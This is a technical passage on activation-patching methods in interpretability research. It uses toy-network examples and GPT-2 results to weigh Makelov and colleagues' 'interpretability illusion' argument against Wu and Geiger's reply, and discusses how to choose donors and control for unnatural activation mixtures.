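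The next example uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The table shows the results when x is 1 and the donor's input is 5.

| Edit | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Swap all of h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Delete h₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Delete v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Swapping along v changes the output because h₁ differs between the inputs, and the edit spreads that difference over both h₁ and h₂. The new value of h₂ then affects the output. Deleting v reduces the output to zero for the same reason. Both v and h₃ therefore pass the swap and deletion tests, so running both tests doesn't distinguish them. Swapping all of h₁ and h₂ does reveal the problem with v, because the donor's h₂ is also zero and the swap leaves h₂ unchanged.

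Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The heads that copy the right name depend on a signal about which name came first. Replacing that signal with the one from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction along which such swaps have the largest effect, first in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, then in the residual stream.

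An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers used this to split the learned direction into a connected part, which affects the output, and a disconnected part, which does not. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as connected if the three main name-copying heads could read it.

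| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That makes it hard to believe that the first direction reflects something GPT-2 learned to do in that layer.

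### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects h₃, the one value that carries the signal in the toy network. The h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the connected part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

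That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues say that rescaling to unit length would reduce the effect further. In this network, rescaling increases the effect. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which points the same way as the output weights, so swapping along it copies the donor's output exactly and gives 5. But the connected part of the misleading direction v points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, v would keep 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test can identify the misleading direction in a network with a single output.

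Their more general objection, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that real inputs make activations vary along connected and disconnected directions together. A direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part, so having one is not enough reason to dismiss the direction. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they report success rates around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally share the signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference still matters.

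The strongest evidence against the MLP direction is that swapping the whole layer doesn't work. If the layer normally carried the position signal, replacing all its values with those from the other sentence should change the answer at least somewhat. Alternatively, the layer could contain two signals that cancel, and swapping along one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely to happen in every MLP layer where such directions exist. They also admit that the toy network has an equally valid description, with its hidden values rotated, in which v carries the signal. Their argument therefore depends on treating MLP layers and attention heads as the natural parts of the network.

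They recommend making swaps in the residual stream, because all information at a token position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write and read the direction. The concern applies most to directions that researchers trained to make swaps succeed, such as Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction.

### Unnatural mixtures and the choice of donor

Swapping one component combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the result may be a state that no input produces. In the toy network, the swap along v set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input. The same thing happened in GPT-2, where the MLP's output normally carried little information about the order of the names but distinguished the two orders strongly after the swap. AlterRep can also produce unusual activations because it multiplies components by four.

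Similar donors reduce this risk, but a donor that is too similar may carry the same content and leave nothing to test. Guo and colleagues tried the single nearest donor, larger groups of up to 100 neighbours, and random donors, and their main rankings on factual recall stayed stable. They also exclude any component with an index above 1, since under their theory a valid swap can't produce such values. But an index below 1 doesn't prove that an activation is natural, because a mixture can be unlike anything the network normally produces and still change the score only moderately.

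A swap also needs a control donor to show how much of the effect depends on the content. In an earlier experiment on explanations, Eftekharizadeh copied whole components from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation. The explanation's probabilities moved by 0.194 when the donor's prompt contained the original cue and by 0.189 when it contained the other cue. With all prompts kept the same length, the difference between donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022. Almost all of the effect came from inserting a foreign activation, regardless of which option the cue named.

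Even a clear difference in effect between donors is ambiguous if the donors differ in more than one respect. In the experiments on explanations, the original cue named the option the model had to defend, and the replacement cue named a different one. The swap therefore changed both the option named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and either change could have caused an effect.
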